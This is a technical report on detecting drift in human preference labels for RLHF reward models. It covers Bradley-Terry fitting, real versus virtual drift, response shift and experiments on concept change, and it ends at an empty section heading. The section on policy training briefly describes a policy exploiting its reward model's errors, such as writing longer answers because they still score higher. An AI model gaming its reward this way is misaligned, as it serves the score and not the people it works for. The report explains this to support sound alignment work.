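# Detecting When Human Preference Data Has Changed Its Meaning

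## How preference labels train a reward model

Preference data record people's judgments about which of two AI responses is better. Companies that build language models collect many of these judgments because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can pick the better of two. They use the judgments to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any response. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

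Collecting preference judgments takes weeks or months. If the people making them change their minds during that time about what a good answer is, the later records will mean something different from the earlier ones, even though they look the same. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed many methods, called drift detection, for noticing that a stream of data has changed. How much these methods help with preference data depends on where the records come from and how training uses them.

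### Collecting the labels

Preference data consists of comparisons, each with one prompt and two responses to it. A person, called an annotator, reads both responses and chooses one. The record of that choice is a preference label.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that set the pattern for this kind of training. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers used to train the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the language model to earn high scores from it.

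In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose which of two responses to continue with. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and the workforce changed during the project. Crowdworkers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and gave the remaining comparisons equal weight. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, this is close to general practice, since annotators may use a five- or eight-point scale but almost everyone reduces the answer to a winner and a loser before training.

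Developers often buy their labels from specialised vendors. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a typical contract of six weeks with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions beforehand but use the first weeks for further calibration, so they expect to make some adjustments to what counts as "better". Larger projects run longer. Meta gathered over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) notes that later batches were generally larger, partly because Meta kept adding annotators.

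### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A label records only which response won, whereas a reward model has to output a number for each response. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every response has a score, and that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

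Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of A as a response to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Adding the same constant to all scores leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

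In practice the reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters, θ, so as to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r_θ(x, chosen) − r_θ(x, rejected))

where the sum runs over all N labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

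Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response A is a full page and response B is two sentences, and the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator will choose A. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient a little more than twice as large.

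Even a good reward model fails to predict many labels, because annotators disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI split its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by annotators in the group left out.

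### Training the policy

The language model that trains against the reward model goes by the name of the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity that training maximises has two parts:

J = E[r_θ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first part is the average score of the responses y from the policy π. The second is a penalty that grows as π moves away from π_ref, the model it started from, and β sets the penalty's strength.

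Developers add the penalty because a policy can learn to exploit the errors of its reward model. Anthropic's researchers demonstrated this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. A policy can exploit an outdated preference in its reward model in the same way, for example by learning to write long answers because they still score higher.

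Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labels, so what the labels mean still matters. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, give the DPO loss, which has the same logistic form as the one above. It replaces the score r_θ(x, y) with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more likely the policy has become to write that response.

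### The fixed-standard assumption

The score r_θ(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the response y, not on the week, the annotator or the instructions in force. A developer who sums the loss over months of labels therefore assumes that one fixed scoring function produced them all. Under this assumption annotators can still disagree, because the logistic function allows them to choose the lower-scoring response some of the time, but the scores themselves cannot change.

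This kind of pooling is common. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available by then, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual reading of the labels is reasonable under three conditions: annotators must share an understanding of what they are judging, their views must persist across time and context, and the interface must capture those views without distorting them. The paper accepts that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially when one response is clearly better. Lambert is more skeptical, arguing that preferences drift both during and after labelling, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

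When the assumption fails, the reward model's scores depend partly on how many labels come from each period. In the earlier example of two answers about the sky, suppose that 80% of annotators preferred the long one in the spring but only 40% do in the autumn. With equally many labels from each season, the pooled share preferring the long answer is 60%, and the best-fitting score difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in its favour. Labels from the autumn alone would give the same difference in favour of the short answer. With three times as many labels from the autumn as from the spring, the pooled share would be 50% and the two answers would score the same.

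Pooling labels over more than two responses can produce a ranking that nobody held. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when labels depend on a circumstance missing from the data, a Bradley–Terry fit combines them by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others on average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists annotator type, rubric and situation as examples of such circumstances. The date of a label can be another.

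Suppose 60% of the labels come from months when annotators ranked a thorough answer first, a medium one second and a brief one third. The other 40% come from later months, when they ranked the medium answer first, the brief one second and the thorough one last. If each pair comes up equally often, the medium answer wins 70% of its comparisons, the thorough one 60% and the brief one 20%. The reward model learns the order medium, thorough, brief, which matches neither period. It also ranks the medium answer above the thorough one, even though annotators preferred the thorough one in 60% of the comparisons between the two.

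Training produces no error message when the meaning of the labels changes. The training program reads a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and this format is the same before and after the change. The program can still minimize the loss on any mixture of old and new labels. In that mixture, a pair on which annotators reversed their view looks the same as a pair that was always a close call. Open-ended prompts rarely have a single correct response, so there is no answer key to check the labels against.

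A preference label records which response an annotator chose, but not the criteria for the choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that OpenAI prioritized helpfulness when collecting training labels but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone who received both sets of choices in one file, without the instructions, would see only which responses were preferred.

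### What the datasets record

Training a reward model on preference data requires only the prompt, the two responses and the choice between them. Some datasets also record the date or the strength of the preference. Datasets often lack the information that would help explain a change in what the labels mean.

| Information | In a typical dataset | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, responses, choice | Yes | Which kinds of response win |
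| Date of the label | Sometimes | Whether the choices changed, and when |
| Annotator identity | Often missing | Whether the same people changed or new people arrived |
| Guideline version | Often missing | Whether the instructions changed |
| Repeated items | Often missing | Whether the same comparison now gets a different label |

Huang and colleagues note that HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, has no annotator identifiers, and that many other open datasets do not release them. MultiPref is among the better documented. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses it to study how strongly people prefer one response to another, describes 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each. Each annotation includes separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the time the annotator spent. But the time spent does not show when the label was made. The four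 annotations show how far people agree, but not whether one person would still make the same choice in six months.

Annotator identifiers help detect drift only if each person labels enough comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 annotators in five countries and a median of 67 comparisons per person. Splitting the median annotator's labels into an earlier and a later half leaves about 33 in each, too few to reveal anything but a drastic change. The instructions told annotators to follow their own opinion and not an external rubric, so a record of guideline versions would be little help in determining each person's standard. The organisers also aimed for data that nobody could trace back to an individual, which is a reason to withhold identities, but a random code for each annotator would be enough for drift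 detection.

Repeated items are even rarer. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets because they could use them to compare one annotator's ratings of similar prompts. More widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or dates that such a check requires. Little is known about the data that large companies keep private. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

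### A running example

A hypothetical company has forty annotators who each label 50 comparisons a week, for a total of 2,000 labels. It has already trained a reward model on older labels. Every week, before adding the new labels to the pool, it counts how often the reward model gave the annotator's chosen response the higher score.

At first the reward model agrees with 70% of a batch of 2,000 new labels, close to the figures OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. Later it agrees with 65% of a batch of the same size. Someone who reads the labels the model disagreed with finds many cases where annotators chose a short answer over a long one, and suspects that they have come to prefer shorter answers.

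The drop is easy to miss in any one annotator's work, because a hundred fewer agreements among forty people is two and a half per annotator per week, out of 50 labels each. It also has other possible causes. The company may have rewritten its guidelines or replaced some of its annotators, or its language model may have improved until the two responses in a pair were hard to tell apart. *Llama 2* reports this last effect in Meta's data, where the share of pairs with nearly equal responses rose sharply from batch to batch as better models wrote them. In that case the annotators' standards could be unchanged, and the old labels would still be sound. But if the suspicion about length is right, the company is using those labels to train its policy to write longer answers than its annotators now want.

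## What it means for a label's meaning to change

The company in the running example suspects that its annotators have come to prefer shorter answers. Before it can test this, it has to distinguish a change in what annotators want from a change in what they see, such as a run of prompts that call for short answers. Research on data streams and research on questionnaires each provide a set of definitions for this.

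### Real and virtual drift

Drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data. Let x stand for a comparison (a prompt and two responses) and y for the annotator's choice. P_t(x, y) is then the probability that at time t an annotator receives comparison x and makes choice y. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, say that drift occurs between times t and u when

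P_t(x, y) ≠ P_u(x, y)

This joint probability is a product of two factors, as Lu, Liu and colleagues explain in *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020):

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x)

P(x) describes which comparisons annotators see, and P(y | x) describes how they label each one. Real drift is a change in P(y | x), while virtual drift is a change in P(x) alone. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates real drift with a reader of property news who buys a house and starts looking for a holiday destination. The same kinds of article keep arriving, but the relevant ones are now about holiday homes.

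Suppose the company's annotators choose the shorter answer 70% of the time on programming questions and 40% of the time on everything else. If programming questions make up 10% of the prompts, the shorter answer wins 43% of comparisons overall. If a new coding product raises that share to 40%, the shorter answer wins 52%. This is virtual drift, because annotators would still label each comparison as before. It would be real drift if the prompts stayed the same and the 70% and 40% figures rose.

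Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, treat drift as a statistical dependence between data and time. In these terms, real drift exists if a label's date helps predict the choice even for someone who already knows the comparison.

Virtual drift is easier to find than real drift. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, note that virtual drift can be detected without labels, whereas detecting real drift typically requires them. Preference data always come with labels, but most comparisons appear only once, so nobody can observe P(y | x) for the same x at two different times. An analyst has to group similar comparisons and check whether the choices within a group have changed. If the grouping ignores something that matters, such as whether a prompt is about programming,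 virtual drift will look like real drift.

Authors disagree about the names. Webb and colleagues call a change in P(y | x) "class drift" and a change in P(x) "covariate drift", and add the word "pure" when the other factor stays fixed. This report calls their pure covariate drift "virtual drift". They also criticise a narrower definition of class drift that requires P(x | y) to stay constant. In their counterexample, a factory makes equal numbers of two products, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then halves the defect rate of one product, so that product's share of all defective items falls from a half to a third. The narrower definition excludes this case because P(x | y) has changed, even though the product's defect rate, P(y | x), has changed too.

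"Virtual drift" has had several meanings too. According to Gama and colleagues, it originally meant an apparent change caused by the data leaving something out. This older meaning is useful for preference data, which often leave out who gave each label.

### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift

Drift can also be sudden, gradual or incremental. If the company issues a new guideline on Monday and everyone follows it at once, the drift is sudden. If annotators adopt it one by one, the drift is gradual, and for several weeks some labels follow the old standard and others the new one. In incremental drift, the standard itself passes through many intermediate stages, so there is no such mixture of old and new. For example, annotators who have read thousands of long answers might tire of them a little more each week.

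In recurring drift, annotators return to an earlier standard. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that vendors may rotate workers between safety labelling, which can involve distressing material, and ordinary preference comparisons. If the strain of one task affected judgments in the other and then wore off, the annotators' standard would shift and return with every rotation. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and has no data showing that it happens.

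A before-and-after comparison can miss a standard that changes and then changes back. Webb and colleagues therefore distinguish the magnitude of drift, the distance between the starting and ending distributions, from its path length, the total of all the movement in between. If annotators turn against long answers in March and return to their old view in October, the drift from January to December has zero magnitude but a positive path length.

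The word "gradual" causes more confusion than the others. Cerqueira and colleagues use it for a period in which two standards coexist, as this report does. Webb and colleagues use it for any drift that proceeds in small steps, and call the mixture "probabilistic drift". They write it as

P_t = (1 − f_t) · P_old + f_t · P_new

where f_t is the probability that the new distribution applies, and rises from 0 to 1. They define incremental drift as steady movement away from the old distribution and towards the new one, which a probabilistic mixture can also satisfy.

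Gradual and incremental drift can be hard to tell apart in preference data. In the earlier example of two answers about the sky, the share preferring the long one fell from 80% to 40%. It would pass through 60% on the way in either case. To distinguish them, the company would need to know who gave each label. If annotators switch one by one, some will choose long answers at the old rate and some at the new rate, whereas if they all change incrementally, each will choose them at a rate somewhere in between.

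### What can change in a standard

Real drift means that annotators would label the same comparison differently, but a standard can change in several ways, and some of them leave no mark on the labels. A simple model shows which. Suppose an annotator gives each response a score:

score(x, A) = w · f(x, A) + c

Here f is a list of the response's features, such as accuracy and length, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The product w · f multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results. The constant c stands for general leniency, so a strict annotator has a low c. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, which gives

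P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (f(x, A) − f(x, B)))

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to model how people choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differ in eight features, including years on the waiting list and the life years that a transplant would add. The paper also fits a separate logistic model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the importance of the features changed.

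Suppose an annotator gives a weight of 1 to each point of accuracy and 0.5 to each hundred words of length. The table shows how often this annotator would choose response A in three comparisons, before and after each of three changes.

| Response A, compared with B | Original standard | Stricter (lower c) | Both weights halved | Weight of length cut to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words longer, 1 point less accurate | 73% | 73% | 62% | 35% |
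| Same length, 2 points more accurate | 88% | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| 400 words longer, equally accurate | 88% | 88% | 73% | 60% |

Strictness has no effect on a pairwise choice if c lowers both responses' scores by the same amount, because it then cancels. A bonus for whichever response appears first would not cancel, and strictness would still matter if annotators could reject both responses as bad. Strictness affects absolute labels more. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked antitheses in research papers as annoying or not. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, which the annotator labelled on a different day. The items came in random order, so the rate rose for all groups of papers alike, and the change had less effect on comparisons between groups.

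Halving all the weights moves every choice closer to 50:50 without changing which option is more likely to be chosen. An annotator who cares half as much about every feature produces the same probabilities as one who cares as much as before but chooses more erratically, so no number of pairwise labels can distinguish the two. If the company's comparisons were all equally hard, a 27% reduction in the weights would lower the reward model's agreement with its annotators from 70% to 65%.

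The company's evidence about length is weaker than it looks. If the reward model usually favours the longer answer, careless annotators will also produce many disagreements in which the shorter answer wins.

Cutting only the weight of length, by contrast, can change which response the annotator favours. In the top row, the longer answer used to win most of the time and now loses most of the time. The annotator still likes length, as the bottom row shows, but a hundred extra words used to make up for half a point of accuracy and now make up for only a tenth of a point. Halving both weights would have left this trade-off unchanged. Geometrically, the favoured response depends on the direction of the vector w and not on its magnitude.

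The angle between the old and new arrows indicates how many comparisons are affected. If the feature differences between responses are spread evenly in all directions, turning the arrow by θ radians reverses the favourite in a share θ/π of comparisons. The arrow in the example turns by about 21 degrees, so the favourite changes in about 21/180, or 12%, of them. In real data, the share depends on which comparisons come up. The middle row does not change because its two answers are equally long, so a company that tested only pairs of equal length would not detect a change in length preference. Webb and colleagues call a change that affects only some inputs "subconcept drift".

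### Measurement invariance and response shift

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give people the same questionnaire twice. If the answers differ, the people may have changed, or they may be using the questionnaire differently. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it gives the same results for different groups, or at different times, as long as the thing it measures is the same. For preference labels, invariance over time means that P(y | x) stays constant.

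Invariance can also fail between annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may answer consistently, so checking consistency alone will not reveal that they are judging different things.

In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied change in organisations, distinguished three reasons why answers might differ between occasions. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains them with ratings of managers. In alpha change, the managers' behaviour has changed. In beta change, a person rates the same behaviour 2 on one occasion and 3 on another because their personal scale has changed. In gamma change, the person has come to understand the quality being rated, such as "peer leadership", differently. The paper further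 divides beta change into a constant shift in all ratings, which corresponds to c, and a stretching or shrinking of the scale, which corresponds to the size of w.

Health researchers use the term "response shift" for a related problem. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an effect that occurs when change in the quality being measured does not fully explain the change in people's answers. In one form, recalibration, a patient might rate chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffer the far worse pain of renal colic, and afterwards rate the same back pain at 3. In reprioritization, the components of the quality change in importance. After a car crash that leaves a lasting disability, for instance, good relationships may become more important to someone's quality of life than physical functioning. In reconceptualization, people redefine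 the quality itself.

These ideas fit the w · f + c model fairly well:

| What changes | Term from questionnaire research | Example | Effect on pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses | Alpha change, or true change | The policy writes more accurate answers | New comparisons, with P(y given x) unchanged |
| c | Beta change, or recalibration | Annotators become stricter about everything | None |
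| Size of w | Beta change, or recalibration | Every difference counts for less | Choices move towards 50:50 |
| Direction of w | Reprioritization | Accuracy gains weight relative to length | Some trade-offs reverse |
| The features in f | Gamma change, or reconceptualization | "Helpful" comes to include emotional support | Some trade-offs reverse |

True change usually appears as virtual drift, because the text of a comparison is fixed and only new comparisons can contain better responses. Changes in facts about the world are an exception. A response that names a country's prime minister may be right in May and wrong after an election in June. The text and the annotator's standard are the same, but the annotator should now choose the other response, so P(y | x) has changed.

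Researchers have found these categories hard to separate in practice. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, asked 110 students to evaluate their instructor on 16 items, early in a course and again around the first exam. They applied three published methods to the same answers. Two led to reasonably similar conclusions about the kind of change, and the third led to rather different ones. According to *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, what looks like reprioritization may be an uneven recalibration, and vice versa.

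These methods also need several answers from each person on each occasion. *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* tested in steps whether the items still grouped in the same way, whether each item still had the same importance, and whether people still used the answer options in the same way. It treated a failure at the first step as reconceptualization, at the second as reprioritization, and at the third as recalibration. A preference label is a single choice between two responses, so it has no set of items to compare. MultiPref comes closer because it includes separate judgments of three qualities.

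### Hard cases

Suppose the company replaces twenty of its forty annotators. The twenty who stay still choose the long answer in some comparison 70% of the time. The newcomers choose it 40% of the time, as they would have before they joined. The overall share falls from 70% to 55%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Whether this is real drift depends on what x includes. If x is only the prompt and the responses, P(y | x) has changed and the drift is real. If x also includes the annotator's identity, only the mix of annotators has changed and the drift is virtual. It is also virtual in the original sense that Gama and colleagues describe, since the apparent change comes from missing information. In either case, the reward model has no access to identities and has to fit the changed labels. In InstructGPT, reward models were 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences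 of annotators whose labels they had not trained on. Replacing every annotator might therefore account for about half of the company's five-point drop.

Opposite changes create the reverse problem. Suppose all forty annotators choose the long answer 60% of the time, and then twenty of them move to 80% and the other twenty to 40%. Every annotator's standard has changed, but the pooled share is still 60%, so by definition there is no drift. The agreement rate doesn't reveal the change either, since two annotators picked at random agree on this comparison about 52% of the time both before and after. The company would have to follow individual annotators across many comparisons to notice that some now choose long answers more often and others less often. Standard methods for finding response shift are also vulnerable to this problem because, according to *Critical examination of current response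 shift methods*, several of them assume that most people shift in the same direction.

Opposite changes in annotators' preferences do not always cancel exactly. If every annotator favours A by a score difference of 1, A has a 73% chance of winning. If the difference then rises by 1.5 for half of the annotators and falls by 1.5 for the rest, their probabilities of choosing A become 92% and 38%, which average 65%. The logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so the gains are smaller than the losses. In the pooled labels, this deep split between two groups would look like a small increase in noise.

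A new guideline is an easier case. Webb and colleagues give the example of a change in tax law, after which different taxpayers count as compliant. An instruction to prefer concise answers likewise changes P(y | x), so it causes real drift even if the annotators' private tastes stay the same. The company caused this drift deliberately, and Bedeian and colleagues note that gamma change may be the whole purpose of an intervention, for example when an organisation wants all its managers to understand "peer leadership" in the same way. Labels from before the guideline accurately record a standard that the company has given up.

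Annotators may also get better at the job. In image labelling, where each label can be checked against a correct answer, skill can vary within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a dataset in which crowdworkers each classified 200 images. One annotator, selected because their accuracy changed, improved over the first trials, was nearly perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering.

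When annotators get better at spotting errors, their labels can look as if their standards have changed. Suppose the annotator from earlier, who gives accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, compares two answers, one of which is 200 words longer but two points less accurate. If the annotator notices only a fifth of any difference in accuracy, the longer answer wins 65% of the time. If the annotator later learns to notice the whole difference, it wins 27% of the time. The annotator cares about accuracy as much as before, but an analyst who fitted weights to the labels would conclude that it had become five times as important to this person. This is still real drift, since the same comparison now gets a different label, but here the company has good reason to trust the new labels more than the old.

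The hardest case is a real change in social values. Suppose people, including annotators, gradually come to think that an AI system should not flatter its users. The direction of w changes slowly, which is incremental real drift. Whether it is also response shift depends on what the labels should measure. If the reward model should reflect what people want now, the annotators' choices record a true change, and the old labels are out of date. If it should reflect a fixed written policy, the target has not changed and the annotators have moved away from it.

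The cause of the change also matters. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection but ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. People in their study who came to rely on fewer features might have been tired, or they might have worked out what mattered to them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions may also push many annotators in the same direction at once. If so, collecting more labels under those conditions would not average the effect away. A change of values and a period of stress could turn w in the same direction and produce the same labels. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish such causes using choices alone and also need to collect people's reasons.

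## Evidence that annotators' standards change

Most evidence that people's standards change comes from tasks such as sorting coloured dots, reading X-rays and marking exams. Few published studies have followed the annotators who label preference data. The studies of other tasks show what can change a standard and how fast, but we have to infer whether their findings apply to preference labelling.

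Many of these studies also measure a loss of accuracy, which is different from a change in standards. Annotators who lose accuracy make more mistakes by their own standard, for instance because they are tired, while those whose standard has changed may be as careful as ever but want something else. Giving recent labels more weight would help if annotators' standards had changed but hurt if their accuracy had fallen.

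### Direct evidence

A direct test would be to have the same annotators judge the same comparisons again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar evidence in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for language model responses. They collected cases where one annotator had given different scores to an identical prompt and response, and sorted them by likely cause. In 57% of the cases, the content gave the annotator no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 32%, legitimate ways of judging the response conflicted. They classified only one case, or 2%, as a genuinely unstable preference. This is weak evidence against drift, because there were few cases.

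*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their preference judgments after three days. Three days is long enough to reveal random inconsistency but too short to reveal a slow change of standard. Keswani and colleagues followed people over several sessions, but their participants chose between kidney patients rather than AI responses. Companies could look for drift in their unpublished records.

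### Seeing more outputs

People may not know what they want from a language model until they have read some of its outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this effect "criteria drift". They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs, and watched nine industry practitioners use it. In the standard task, a model extracted entity names from 100 tweets. The practitioners chose or wrote criteria for a good output, graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and thought aloud.

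Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, and at first they rejected any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag in "#Nike" while others gave just the name, and began to rethink what the hashtag rule should forbid.

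These are changes of standard, since nothing suggests that the participants became worse at reading tweets. But each session lasted only 45 to 75 minutes, and the researchers counted how many people changed their criteria, not how many grades changed as a result. The study therefore shows that criteria drift happens, but gives little idea of how large it is or how long it lasts.

Labels may also understate how much annotators' standards change. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. An annotator who does this has changed their mind, but their labels don't show it.

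The participants graded single outputs, and in a pairwise choice a general increase in leniency would cancel out. Relaxing a specific rule, however, can still change which output an annotator prefers. Suppose output A lists ten entities, one of which is not a proper noun, and output B lists ten, six of which are not. Both outputs fail the strict rule, so an annotator would have to choose between them on other grounds. A has a clear advantage under the relaxed rule because it passes and B fails.

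In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) questioned whether people's criteria really drift or whether people are only reacting to the outputs in front of them. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users. Each person wrote criteria for three scenarios, first after reading only the prompt and then after reading three outputs from different language models. The number of criteria was similar in both phases, but their subjects changed. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting before they saw the outputs, and an average of 1.4 afterwards.

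The criteria of experts and lay users also became more alike, often because both groups asked for features they had just seen. For example, after seeing an output that began by explaining that a food product was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added the criterion that an answer should say right away whether a product is ideal. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that people who see the same outputs may update their beliefs in the same direction.

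Some new criteria may only record standards the annotator already held. After an output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. The dietitian had probably disapproved of them all along and had not thought to mention them. In that case, the written list of criteria would grow but the dietitian's preference labels would stay the same, because the dietitian would have rejected such an output from the start.

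All participants saw the same three outputs for a given scenario, so the study cannot show whether other outputs would have led to other criteria. An experiment could settle this by showing two groups different outputs and then asking both to judge a common set. If the changes last, a company that trains on preference labels has early labels that are out of date. If the changes are reactions to recent outputs, annotators' standards may shift each time an updated policy starts to write differently.

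### A changed mix of cases

People can widen a concept when examples of it become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, this group called some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The other group saw a constant mix, and its judgments hardly changed.

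The researchers varied the experiment in six further studies, with these results:

| Study | People | What they judged | What was different | Judgments at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Dots | Blue dots became rare | More dots called blue |
| 2 | 39 | Dots | A warning that blue dots would become rare | More dots called blue |
| 3 | 91 | Dots | Some people had instructions to be consistent, and some also had a chance of a $10 bonus | More dots called blue |
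| 4 | 37 | Dots | For some people, the fall was sudden | More dots called blue |
| 5 | 22 | Dots | Blue dots became common | Fewer dots called blue |
| 6 | 48 | Faces | Threatening faces became rare | More faces called threatening |
| 7 | 84 | Research proposals | Unethical proposals became rare | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

The last study most resembles judging AI responses, because people read short texts and made ethical decisions about them. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that was described as a remedy for itching but would actually cause it.

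In these experiments, virtual drift caused real drift, because changing the mix of items led people to label the same items differently. An analyst who finds that the mix of comparisons has changed therefore cannot assume that the annotators' standard stayed the same. One explanation, which Albrecht and Spektor (2025) discuss in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, is that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have seen. When nearly all dots are purple, a dot halfway between the two colours is one of the bluest.

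Levari and colleagues could not measure accuracy, because "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) created one by defining "blue" as the correct answer for dots in the blue half of the range. They could then calculate two quantities from signal detection theory: d′, which measures how well a person can tell the two categories apart, and the criterion, which measures how much evidence the person needs before saying "blue".

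In one study of 51 people, each person judged whether dots were blue, 600 with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue once blue dots were rare, as in the earlier studies. With feedback, they called fewer of them blue. In both conditions, people's ability to tell the colours apart (d′) stayed largely the same, while their standard for calling a dot blue (the criterion) shifted.

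Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "no" more often and compensate by saying "yes" more. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and become more cautious. Preference annotators are more like the people without feedback, since open-ended prompts have no answer key. But they may get feedback while a vendor calibrates them, and the effect could last. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who did the feedback condition first showed no widening afterwards.

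The effect is also weaker in some settings. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with images of skin lesions, found only a slight and statistically non-significant widening without feedback. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not of men's.

None of these experiments used pairs, so we can only infer that they are relevant to preference labels. As a policy improves during training, annotators read fewer bad responses. If they rarely see rude answers, they might begin to count curt ones as rude. This wider concept of rudeness could reverse their choice between a curt, accurate response and a friendly, slightly wrong one, though it makes no difference when both responses are equally curt. Studies 2 and 3 suggest that a warning in the guidelines might not prevent this shift.

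### Fatigue and time on task

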